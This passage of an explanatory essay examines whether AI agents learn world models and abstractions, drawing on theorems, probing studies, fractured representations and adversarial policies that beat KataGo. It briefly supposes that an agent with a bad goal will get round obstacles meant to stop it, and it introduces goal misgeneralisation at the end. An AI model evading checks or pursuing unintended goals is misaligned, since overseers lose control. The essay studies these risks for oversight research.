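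### A guarantee based on competence

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It is given a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach cell 5, then return to cell 1", or a list of alternative sequences, any of which counts as success. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

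The theorem's only other requirement is that the agent be competent. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal no deeper than n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy for that goal. If the best policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. This definition does not depend on the agent's network or training.

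Richens and colleagues use only such an agent's choices to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The full set of these probabilities is a world model.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the floor of the five-cell corridor is slippery at cell 3, so that a step right from there reaches cell 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The researcher gives the agent the goal of either stepping left now and then succeeding in at most k of 50 attempts to cross, or stepping right now and then succeeding in more than k. The agent can't affect how many attempts succeed, so its only real decision is the first step, which shows which outcome it is betting on.

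The researcher asks the same question for each value of k. When k is 34, "more than 34" is the better bet, with a 57 per cent chance of success. When k is 35, "at most 35" is better, with a 55 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore changes its first step at k = 35, and 35/50 gives the true probability, 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because it has to achieve at least 90 per cent of the better bet's chance of success, and the worse bet achieves only 76 per cent of it at k = 34 and 81 per cent at k = 35.

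Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for getting into position and stepping and one for the result. The first step adds another, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the researcher recovers the whole model, with an error in each probability of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for several agents.

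| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.1 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.134 | 0.044 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

An agent that fails often can still have an accurate model if it keeps some competence at very deep goals. For any failure rate below 1, the limit on the model's error shrinks towards zero as the goal depth n grows.

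The result is weakest for rare events. In the first row, the limit for P = 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. An event with a 1 per cent chance has about a 60 per cent chance of never happening in 50 attempts, so the agent should bet on "at most k" for every k. An agent that thought the event impossible would bet the same way. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect or short-sighted agent need only learn a sparse model covering the more common transitions.

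Other goals might expose such a gap. If the environment also contains a fair coin, the agent could face a choice between one occurrence of the rare event, with a probability of 1 in 100, and eight heads in a row, with a probability of 1 in 256. An agent that thought the event impossible would choose the coin and exceed its permitted failure rate. But this helps an observer only if the agent is competent at such goals. Many accidents begin with a rare event, and an agent that has done well on the 50-attempt bets may still know nothing about rare events.

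The theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer failures from errors in an agent's world model. Suppose an agent's bets imply a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.5. This error of 0.2 is larger than the limit for a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 15, so the agent must exceed that failure rate on at least one goal of depth 15 or less. An observer who knows what an agent has had no chance to learn can therefore predict that it will fail on some goal, but not which one.

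### Recovered models, and agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Because each action had at most five possible outcomes, their average probability was at least 0.2, so an error of 0.034 made the best recovered models usable but not exact. Increasing the goal depth from 100 to 600 barely reduced the error, presumably because the method had already extracted most of what the agents had learned.

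All of these agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked because they did well on average, which is encouraging, since real agents are usually good at some tasks and bad at others. However, the researchers had built the agents to plan with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover an existing model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model develops one. The Sokoban networks provide better evidence that this happens.

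A second theorem covers agents that only need to reach the right state on their next step. Their choices don't limit what the environment's probabilities could be. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. In the slippery corridor, stepping right is the best way to reach cell 4 from cell 3 whether the step succeeds 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

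The pressure to learn a world model therefore comes from having many goals that take several steps. It doesn't apply to a program that makes one-off classifications, or to an agent trained on a single task, for which a rough map from states to best actions may be enough.

### Randomness and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random, and few see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomises, the researcher looks for the value of k at which it starts to favour the other bet. The limit on the error is looser, rising from 0.075 to about 0.12 with 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and P = 0.5. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every bet would always have at least half the best possible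 chance, even though its choices would carry no information.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. The agent only has to choose well between two simple sequences, such as the event happening r times in a row or failing to happen s times in a row. This makes the competence assumption easier to believe.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it looks. Cifuentes notes that it holds even if all states look identical to the agent, which could then achieve a goal without knowing it had. This is possible because the goals are defined by the true states and have no deadline. The agent needs to know the probabilities only for its first decision, when it places its bet. It can then wander at random until it happens to reach the right state. If the goals were defined by what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing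 nothing about the dynamics. Penalising slowness might also break the result. Real agents mostly have to work from observations and finish on time, so their case remains largely open.

### Models of cause and effect

An agent can predict how its environment responds to its own actions without knowing what causes what. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent can learn the probability of every combination and plan for any goal without knowing which drives the other, because the same probabilities fit both possibilities. If a visitor then holds a lighter to the thermometer, only an agent that knows the temperature drives the reading can tell that the room is still cold.

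Richens and Everitt had already proved for this case, in 2024, that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The ordinary world model still contains some causal information, since it covers the effects of the agent's own actions. For example, an agent that can heat the thermometer itself will learn what happens when it does.

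The causal theorem is more relevant to behaviour out of distribution, because it concerns changes that come from outside the agent. But its conclusion that an agent has causal knowledge depends on the agent behaving robustly. An overseer who has watched an agent only in its training environment doesn't know whether it is robust, so they can't use the theorem to work out whether it has a causal model.

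### Whether different learners find the same concepts

A table of transition probabilities is an awkward way to describe anything as large as a city. People use concepts such as "bridge" and "traffic" instead, and they will find an agent easier to predict if it divides up the world in roughly the same way. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that it probably will. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect on things far away, that the small remainder corresponds to the concepts people use, and that a wide range of learning systems will discover the same concepts.

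Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have made part of this precise with what they call natural latents. A latent is a variable that a learner introduces to explain its observations. Take a bent coin that lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and let X₁ and X₂ be two separate runs of 100 tosses. The coin's bias, Λ, is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, at least very nearly:

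- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

If each run were a single toss, redundancy would fail, because one toss can't reveal the bias.

These conditions make the concept stable across learners. Suppose a second learner expects the same patterns of tosses but explains them with a different latent M, perhaps the coin's shape and material. If M also satisfies mediation, the two runs are independent given M. But if the bias could still vary once M was fixed, each run would reveal it, and the runs would be correlated. So M must determine the bias. The second learner may know more than the first, but its latent includes the first learner's concept. If the conditions hold only approximately, M determines the bias only approximately.

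The argument requires both learners to expect the same observations, so it can fail out of distribution. In the original corridor, the cell that the lamp and the parcel share throughout training is a perfect natural latent, because each object reveals it and nothing else connects them. An agent that tracks the lamp and an agent that tracks the parcel therefore have concepts that translate into each other without loss, but the translation fails once the objects are apart. The mathematics shows that learners will agree about concepts that meet the two conditions in the situations they have learned from. It is an empirical question how many useful concepts meet those conditions in the real world, and how many still do when circumstances change.

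#### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of the relevant evidence comes from comparing networks that different groups trained separately. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In their analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same events.

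Two networks may represent the same image with numbers that have nothing obvious in common, so the researchers compared which images each network represents as similar. For each image, they listed its nearest neighbours in both networks and measured how much the lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well across many tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text grouped the items more like the vision models did.

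Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Large networks are more likely than small ones to be able to reach the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every observation preserves all the information about an event. There, some common training methods make the similarity of two observations a and b equal to

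log [ P(a and b occur close together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

plus a constant. If each event has exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for text, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

Real captions leave out some of what an image shows, and when the researchers used more detailed ones, agreement between language and vision models rose, as the theory predicts. But the highest score in the main comparison of the two kinds of model was 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. If each list contained ten neighbours, fewer than two would be shared. This is well above chance, since unrelated lists drawn from 1,000 images would share about 1 per cent of their entries, but most of the neighbours differ.

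Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They also exclude special-purpose systems from their hypothesis and note that robotics had not shown the same convergence. In one of their comparisons, a family of vision models trained with captions matched language models more closely than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on image classification alone, which suggests that narrow training can undo some of the convergence.

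#### What remains after correction

Some of the apparent agreement comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing between the two sets of items to find the score that arises without any real match. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Across images and text, the networks' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Huh and colleagues' main measure compares neighbours, so that part of their evidence still holds. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests separately for shared relations and shared distances, both among near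 neighbours and across the whole set.

If an agent's representations match a person's only in which things are most alike, an overseer should expect the agent to represent a van as similar to a lorry, but can't assume that it draws the boundary of "vehicle" in the same place. Decisions often depend on where that boundary lies.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share structure and collect a wide range of evidence for it. In one experiment they describe, Schnaus and colleagues matched images to category names using only the relations within each set, with no paired examples. With ten categories, 51.1 per cent of the matches were correct, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. In another, Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from people and two AI models about which of several objects was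 the odd one out. The models' judgements followed dimensions that people can interpret, such as whether something is related to animals, and these corresponded well to the human ones. Other results are much weaker. When He and colleagues compared word similarities in two language models with those in recordings of brain activity, the average correlations were only about 0.06 and 0.09.

Ramidi and Scharp reject the further claim that this shared structure reflects a fundamental level of reality, because it might come from the methods used to produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) develop a full alternative in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that systems share representations where they face the same constraints, such as their senses, goals and energy supply, and differ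 systematically elsewhere. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and it would be odd to call this a failure to converge on human vision.

If all good learners converge on one model of the world, the differences between them should be errors that shrink as they become more capable. Bosch and colleagues cite differences that look like adaptations instead, including the tendency of many vision networks to recognise objects by texture where people rely more on shape. They also point out that the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs, categories and text produced by people. The agreement found so far may therefore extend only to systems trained on human data. Researchers could test this by training networks on very different sensory inputs,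 environments and tasks, but they have done little of this so far.

Most of these networks classify images or predict text, and few take actions. Bosch and colleagues' account fits better with what is known about agents. An agent's rewards determine which differences matter, as in the grid world of Lehnert and colleagues. A language-model agent probably begins with many human concepts, but it is much less certain that long training by reward preserves them.

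### From knowledge of the world to behaviour

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to two older methods, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who wants to predict an agent's behaviour has to work out its policy, and so needs to know both its world model and its goal.

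The theorem doesn't help identify an agent's goal, because it assumes that the agent receives goals from outside and pursues them. In the corridor, an agent that goes to the parcel and one that goes to the lamp can have the same model of how steps change their position and still act differently once the objects are apart. A more accurate model would only make each agent better at reaching its own object.

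People also can't infer an agent's goals just from sharing its concepts. Two chess players can agree completely about what counts as a threat or a weak pawn while each tries to beat the other. If an agent has the same concept of a parcel as a person, the person can describe its possible aims more easily, and there is a concept for a probe to find, but the person still can't tell from this which object the agent will go to.

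A policy can contain information about the world without using it to plan. For the slippery corridor, a researcher could write a table with the correct answer to every bet. Five cells, three actions and five possible results give 75 transitions, so 50 bets on each would make 3,750 entries. Together with a simple rule for walking back to the right cell, the table would let the researcher recover the whole world model, but it would do no planning. A table of answers to every possible goal of depth 101 would be impossibly large, so a broadly competent agent must compress its knowledge somehow. The theorem doesn't settle how. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not what the agent does with it.

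The recovered model also describes the environment, but predicting an agent's mistakes requires knowing its false beliefs. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that addresses this. If the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, right or wrong, an observer can recover that model from the same bets, with the same limit on the error. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which was the point in dispute. Even if the assumption holds, there are limits to inferring behaviour from beliefs.

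The argument for predictability is strong when an overseer knows the agent's goal and has good reason to trust its competence. If somebody blocks the agent's usual route, the overseer can expect it to find another, even if they have never tested that case. Several routes may be equally good, so the overseer can predict the outcome but not the exact moves. By the same reasoning, if the goal is bad, the overseer should expect the agent to get round obstacles, including ones meant to stop it.

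It is hard to check whether an agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal in a large family, whereas real evaluations measure average success on a sample of tasks. A high average doesn't guarantee an accurate world model. Researchers have found networks that score almost perfectly on their training task but lack a coherent model of the known structure of the world behind it.

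## The view that agents learn heuristics that only look like abstractions

An agent with enough heuristics can give the right answers in almost all of its training situations without learning the structure behind them. An observer who sees only the answers may conclude that the agent has learned an abstraction, and then mispredict its behaviour in situations the heuristics don't cover. Researchers who take this view suspect that many apparent world models are collections of such heuristics.

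High scores do little to settle whether an agent has learned an abstraction or a heuristic. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A move is legal if the column has room. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would pick a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Nearly all positions allow the same seven moves, so a test that checks one move at a time can't show whether the program tracks the board. The legal moves from two different positions may not differ until many moves later, so a useful test has to look that far ahead.

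### Directions without a map

The researchers ran such a test on transformers that gave directions in Manhattan. They turned taxi journeys into text, with a starting point, a destination and a compass direction for each street taken. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the distances were slightly different, and a third on random walks. All three produced valid routes for at least 96 per cent of new journeys, and the transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

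The researchers scored "compression" by comparing two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, and the score measures how often the network also allowed the same continuations after both. They scored "distinction" by comparing routes that end in different situations and checking whether the network identified the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's directions with random legal ones, always leaving a valid route to the destination.

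| Training routes | Next direction is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, 1% of directions replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

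The networks trained on shortest routes nearly always failed when one direction in ten changed. A probe could read the current intersection from their activations, but the networks couldn't use that information to get back on course.

The researchers also drew the map that best fitted the routes of the random-walk network. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and others would need flyovers. Correct routes with the same rate of random errors gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the false streets. Yet the network produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when three directions in four were random. Its low compression score partly reflects a strict rule, which counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives each step more than a 1 per cent chance, so a network can lose points for moves it would seldom make.

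### Teaching a network something new

A network might have a good model of its world and still make odd mistakes on the task it trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore look at what it learns next. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the rest according to its inductive bias. If the network has a certain world model, it should fill in the rest in terms of that model's states. Their "inductive bias probe" tests this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, and works as follows when there is a limited number of states:

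1. The researchers choose a world model to test for, which assigns every input to a state.
2. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. They repeat this with new random labels. The main experiments used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
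5. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

One score, R-IB, is the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction. The other, D-IB, is the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions.

Suppose inputs a and b lead to state 1, and c and d lead to state 2. After fine-tuning on one dataset, the network predicts 1, 1, 0, 0 for a, b, c and d. After fine-tuning on another, it predicts 1, 0, 0, 0. The same-state pairs are ab and cd. Predictions match for both pairs after the first dataset, but only for cd after the second, so R-IB is 3/4, or 0.75. The different-state pairs are ac, ad, bc and bd. Predictions differ for all four pairs after the first dataset, but only for ac and ad after the second, so D-IB is 6/8, also 0.75.

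A network that predicted 1 for everything would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so the test needs both scores. Neither score measures accuracy. If a state never appears in the dataset, the network can give it either label, as long as every input in that state gets the same one. When the labels are random, two states share a label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of about 0.5. The published scores use a different scale, on which an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

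#### A line and a board game

There are two test worlds, and in both the network's only input is the list of moves. One is the corridor without its objects, with two to five positions. The other is Othello, in which players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and flip lines of their opponent's tiles. The state in Othello is the board that the moves produce. The table compares networks trained to predict moves before fine-tuning with networks fine-tuned from random weights. An LSTM is an older design that updates a running summary after each move, while a transformer can use the whole list of moves directly.

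| Network | Line of five: R-IB | Line of five: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew, and transformers did worst. The next move the pretrained networks rated most likely was always legal, but this is weak evidence, since a program that always predicted "stay" would also be legal every time.

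The Othello scores are harder to interpret. Pretraining didn't improve the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, which suggests that the network had learned nothing useful about the board. But pretraining plainly helped when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks to report which colour had more tiles on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, and the one with random weights 75.4 per cent.

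The paper combines the two scores into a ratio and reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between that ratio and accuracy on three such questions. It omits the signs of the correlations and concludes that networks with better scores transfer better. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence that the Othello networks lack a usable representation of the board.

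A better-supported result from the same experiments is that the pretrained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often got tiles wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. Grouping boards by legal moves is still an abstraction, but it is too coarse for questions about the whole board.

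### Planets and the law of gravity

In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. The model's squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

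Under Newton's laws, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of that state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of systems. They ran a symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on each of five samples of the network's predictions. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's, and r the distance between them.

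| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

As a check, the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. The regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

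Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The network did fail to learn the force from its fine-tuning data, but the formulas don't show that it had five laws of its own. The five samples are random draws from one test set, so even a network with a single wrong rule should have produced five similar formulas. The planets in the data also have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which makes the formula for sample 2 practically a constant. The regression seems to have found little regularity in the predictions and fitted noise.

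#### Two replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the pretrained weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to the activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. Fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of speed and distance in the deeper layers, but not of mass.

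Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This is a fair objection to the test that used only our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues' larger force test included stars of many different masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on a simulated supernova, which all of them predicted badly. Linear probes recovered almost nothing about the supernova's internal energy, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71 because the network learned the answer during the test.

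The two studies partly address different questions. The probe result shows that the network contains information about force, although the probe was only roughly accurate, with an average error of 24.5 per cent. The fine-tuning result shows that later learning didn't build on that information. If a narrow training stage can erase speed and distance from the network, an overseer who checked it beforehand would mispredict its behaviour afterwards.

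Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the network's inputs and memory. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and represented each bin with a vector that started out random, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the released network had learned the order of the bins only roughly. A circular orbit appeared in its internal map as four fuzzy clouds, and a network can't calculate an inverse-square force without accurate distances. For a simpler one-dimensional task, their fitted scaling law implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

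They then trained networks on simplified orbits of a single planet, using plain coordinates, and varied how many past positions each network could see. They tested what the networks encoded with a linear probe, scored by R², the share of variation it explains. With 100 positions, the probe recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998) and force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it recovered force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks that saw 100 positions had learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while those that saw two had learned Newton's explanation of orbits by a force.

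The ellipse networks would fail a test only for Newton's law, although they had a coherent abstraction and made better long-range predictions. Failing a test for one world model is therefore poor evidence that a network has only heuristics, because it may have a different model. In this case, an observer could have guessed which model a network had from the length of its memory. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so it is unclear whether their networks would use force or ellipses to learn a new task.

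### Board states from local rules

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about Othello. In 2023 Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and found that probes could recover the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe can do this if it labels each tile as "mine" or "theirs" from the perspective of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Many people took this as proof that predicting sequences can produce a world model.

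*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes later work showing that the network computes the board with a large collection of local rules. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs", but only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are tiles on B4 and C4. A person would learn one rule for flipping tiles and apply it along every line.

These findings are compatible. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and the network has an abstraction because it represents what those orders have in common, but it builds that abstraction from local heuristics. Predictions of the network's play based on the board will be right wherever the heuristics cover the position and may be wrong elsewhere. Testing a probe only on ordinary games won't reveal which positions the heuristics fail to cover.

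The training games also matter. In the street-route study, Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the original Othello networks. The network trained on championship games usually failed to group together openings that reach the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers changed some of its moves. The one trained on synthetic games passed both tests. The two had scored about equally on standard probes and counts of legal moves.

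### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues call this patchwork a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network computes a single concept in several disconnected places, and entangled if the parts that serve one concept also interfere with others. They hypothesise that standard training tends to produce both. Ideally, the network would compute each concept once and keep it separate from the rest.

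Their main example is a pair of small networks that produce identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture records the network's response to every possible input. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites while an algorithm mutated the networks that produced them. The researchers gave the other the same layout, started it with random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

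Each neuron's activation also makes a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the copy, the intermediate pictures are irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, but the image was still a skull. In the copy, the changes produced meaningless distortions. The researchers chose which examples to show in the paper but published the full set.

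These networks give the same output for every input, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. The difference shows when the weights change. If one network stores the size of both eyes in a single weight and another stores it separately for each eye, a training step that enlarges the left eye will enlarge both eyes in the first network and only the left in the second. If the second network's weight for the left eye also affects the jaw, the jaw will move too. Similarly, when a developer corrects an agent in a few situations, the correction should carry over to every situation that involves the same concept, but in a fractured network it may reach only some of them and disturb unrelated behaviour.

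Fracture can also matter without further training, in areas where examples are scarce. A network with one general procedure can apply it there, but a network with several local procedures may have none that fits.

The network that draws a skull is very different from a working agent. Training a network on one picture gives it little pressure to reuse what it learns, while Picbreeder's visitors liked regular shapes and its algorithm started from very simple networks. Gradient descent itself may not explain the difference in representations. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up study, found that adding pressure towards regular patterns during training was enough to make activations look more like those in Picbreeder's networks.

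#### Whether large models are different

One reply is that larger networks, trained on far more data, will have to reuse what they learn, and there is some evidence for this. In three trials each, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have one procedure for counting or separate ones that cover more cases, and correct answers can't show which. *Are UFOs Real?* notes that the signs of fracture are more striking in older or smaller models, and that language models have regular internal patterns for some topics, but it raises the same doubt about other topics.

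Tests of large models have been few and small. In the street-route study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fixed the answer. But its compression score was 0.21, because it often accepted different further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, but the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so the task was partly guesswork. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

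### Agents in unfamiliar positions

Most of the networks discussed so far predict sequences. The best evidence about agents comes from Go. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, uses a network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained solely to beat it. The most successful one lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group.

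This opponent won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that examined one position per move, and 973 out of 1,000 against a version that examined 4,096. Looking further ahead barely helped KataGo, presumably because its search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. A human player's idea of a group in danger applies to stones in any arrangement, but KataGo's equivalent evidently worked for the shapes that came up in its own games and failed for rings.

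KataGo then trained against attacks of this kind. The original opponent won only 118 of 2,000 games against the updated network when the network examined one position per move, and none of 400 when it examined 600. But after the researchers fine-tuned the opponent, it beat the updated networks too. In one game, it won with the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner, even though KataGo examined 100,000 positions per move. The extra training had corrected KataGo's judgement of rings in some places and not in others, as one would expect if its concept were fractured. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different type of network, and newly trained opponents beat each one.

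MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, has a related weakness in its world model. Unlike KataGo, which knows the rules of Go, MuZero has to learn a model before it can search. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains that this model predicts only future rewards, values and actions, and doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the environment. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is poor at evaluating policies that the agent hasn't followed.

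In the corridor, a model of this sort might give an accurate value for walking straight to the parcel but a badly wrong one for walking to the far end first, if the agent never did that in training. MuZero still performs well because its policy guides the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate, but this also limits how far planning can improve on that policy. An observer could use the model to forecast what MuZero will do in familiar play, but the forecasts would be poor once something forced the agent to depart from its usual behaviour. This is consistent with the world-model theorem, which guarantees an accurate model only for agents that are competent at a wide range of goals.

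### Predicting an agent from its heuristics

An agent that relies on heuristics can still be predictable to someone who knows what they are. The opponent that won 1,048 games in a row relied on KataGo making the same kind of mistake every time. An observer who knew about the rings would have forecast those results better than one who trusted KataGo's general understanding of Go. Similarly, someone who knows that an Othello network groups boards by their legal moves can predict which boards it is likely to confuse.

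The heuristics and their limits are hard to find. An observer has to learn each rule in the patchwork, where it applies and which rule the agent follows when two conflict. KataGo's weakness involving rings did not show in its results against ordinary opponents. People found it by training a program to search for it, and after the repair they had to train that program again to find where the weakness remained.

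## The view that sound abstractions can carry the wrong goal

KataGo lost games involving rings of stones because its ability to judge when groups were in danger did not extend to rings. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, what the agent has learned about its world still works, but it pursues an outcome its developers did not intend. Researchers who worry about this accept that good abstractions make an agent's skill easier to predict, but argue that its goal can remain as uncertain as before.

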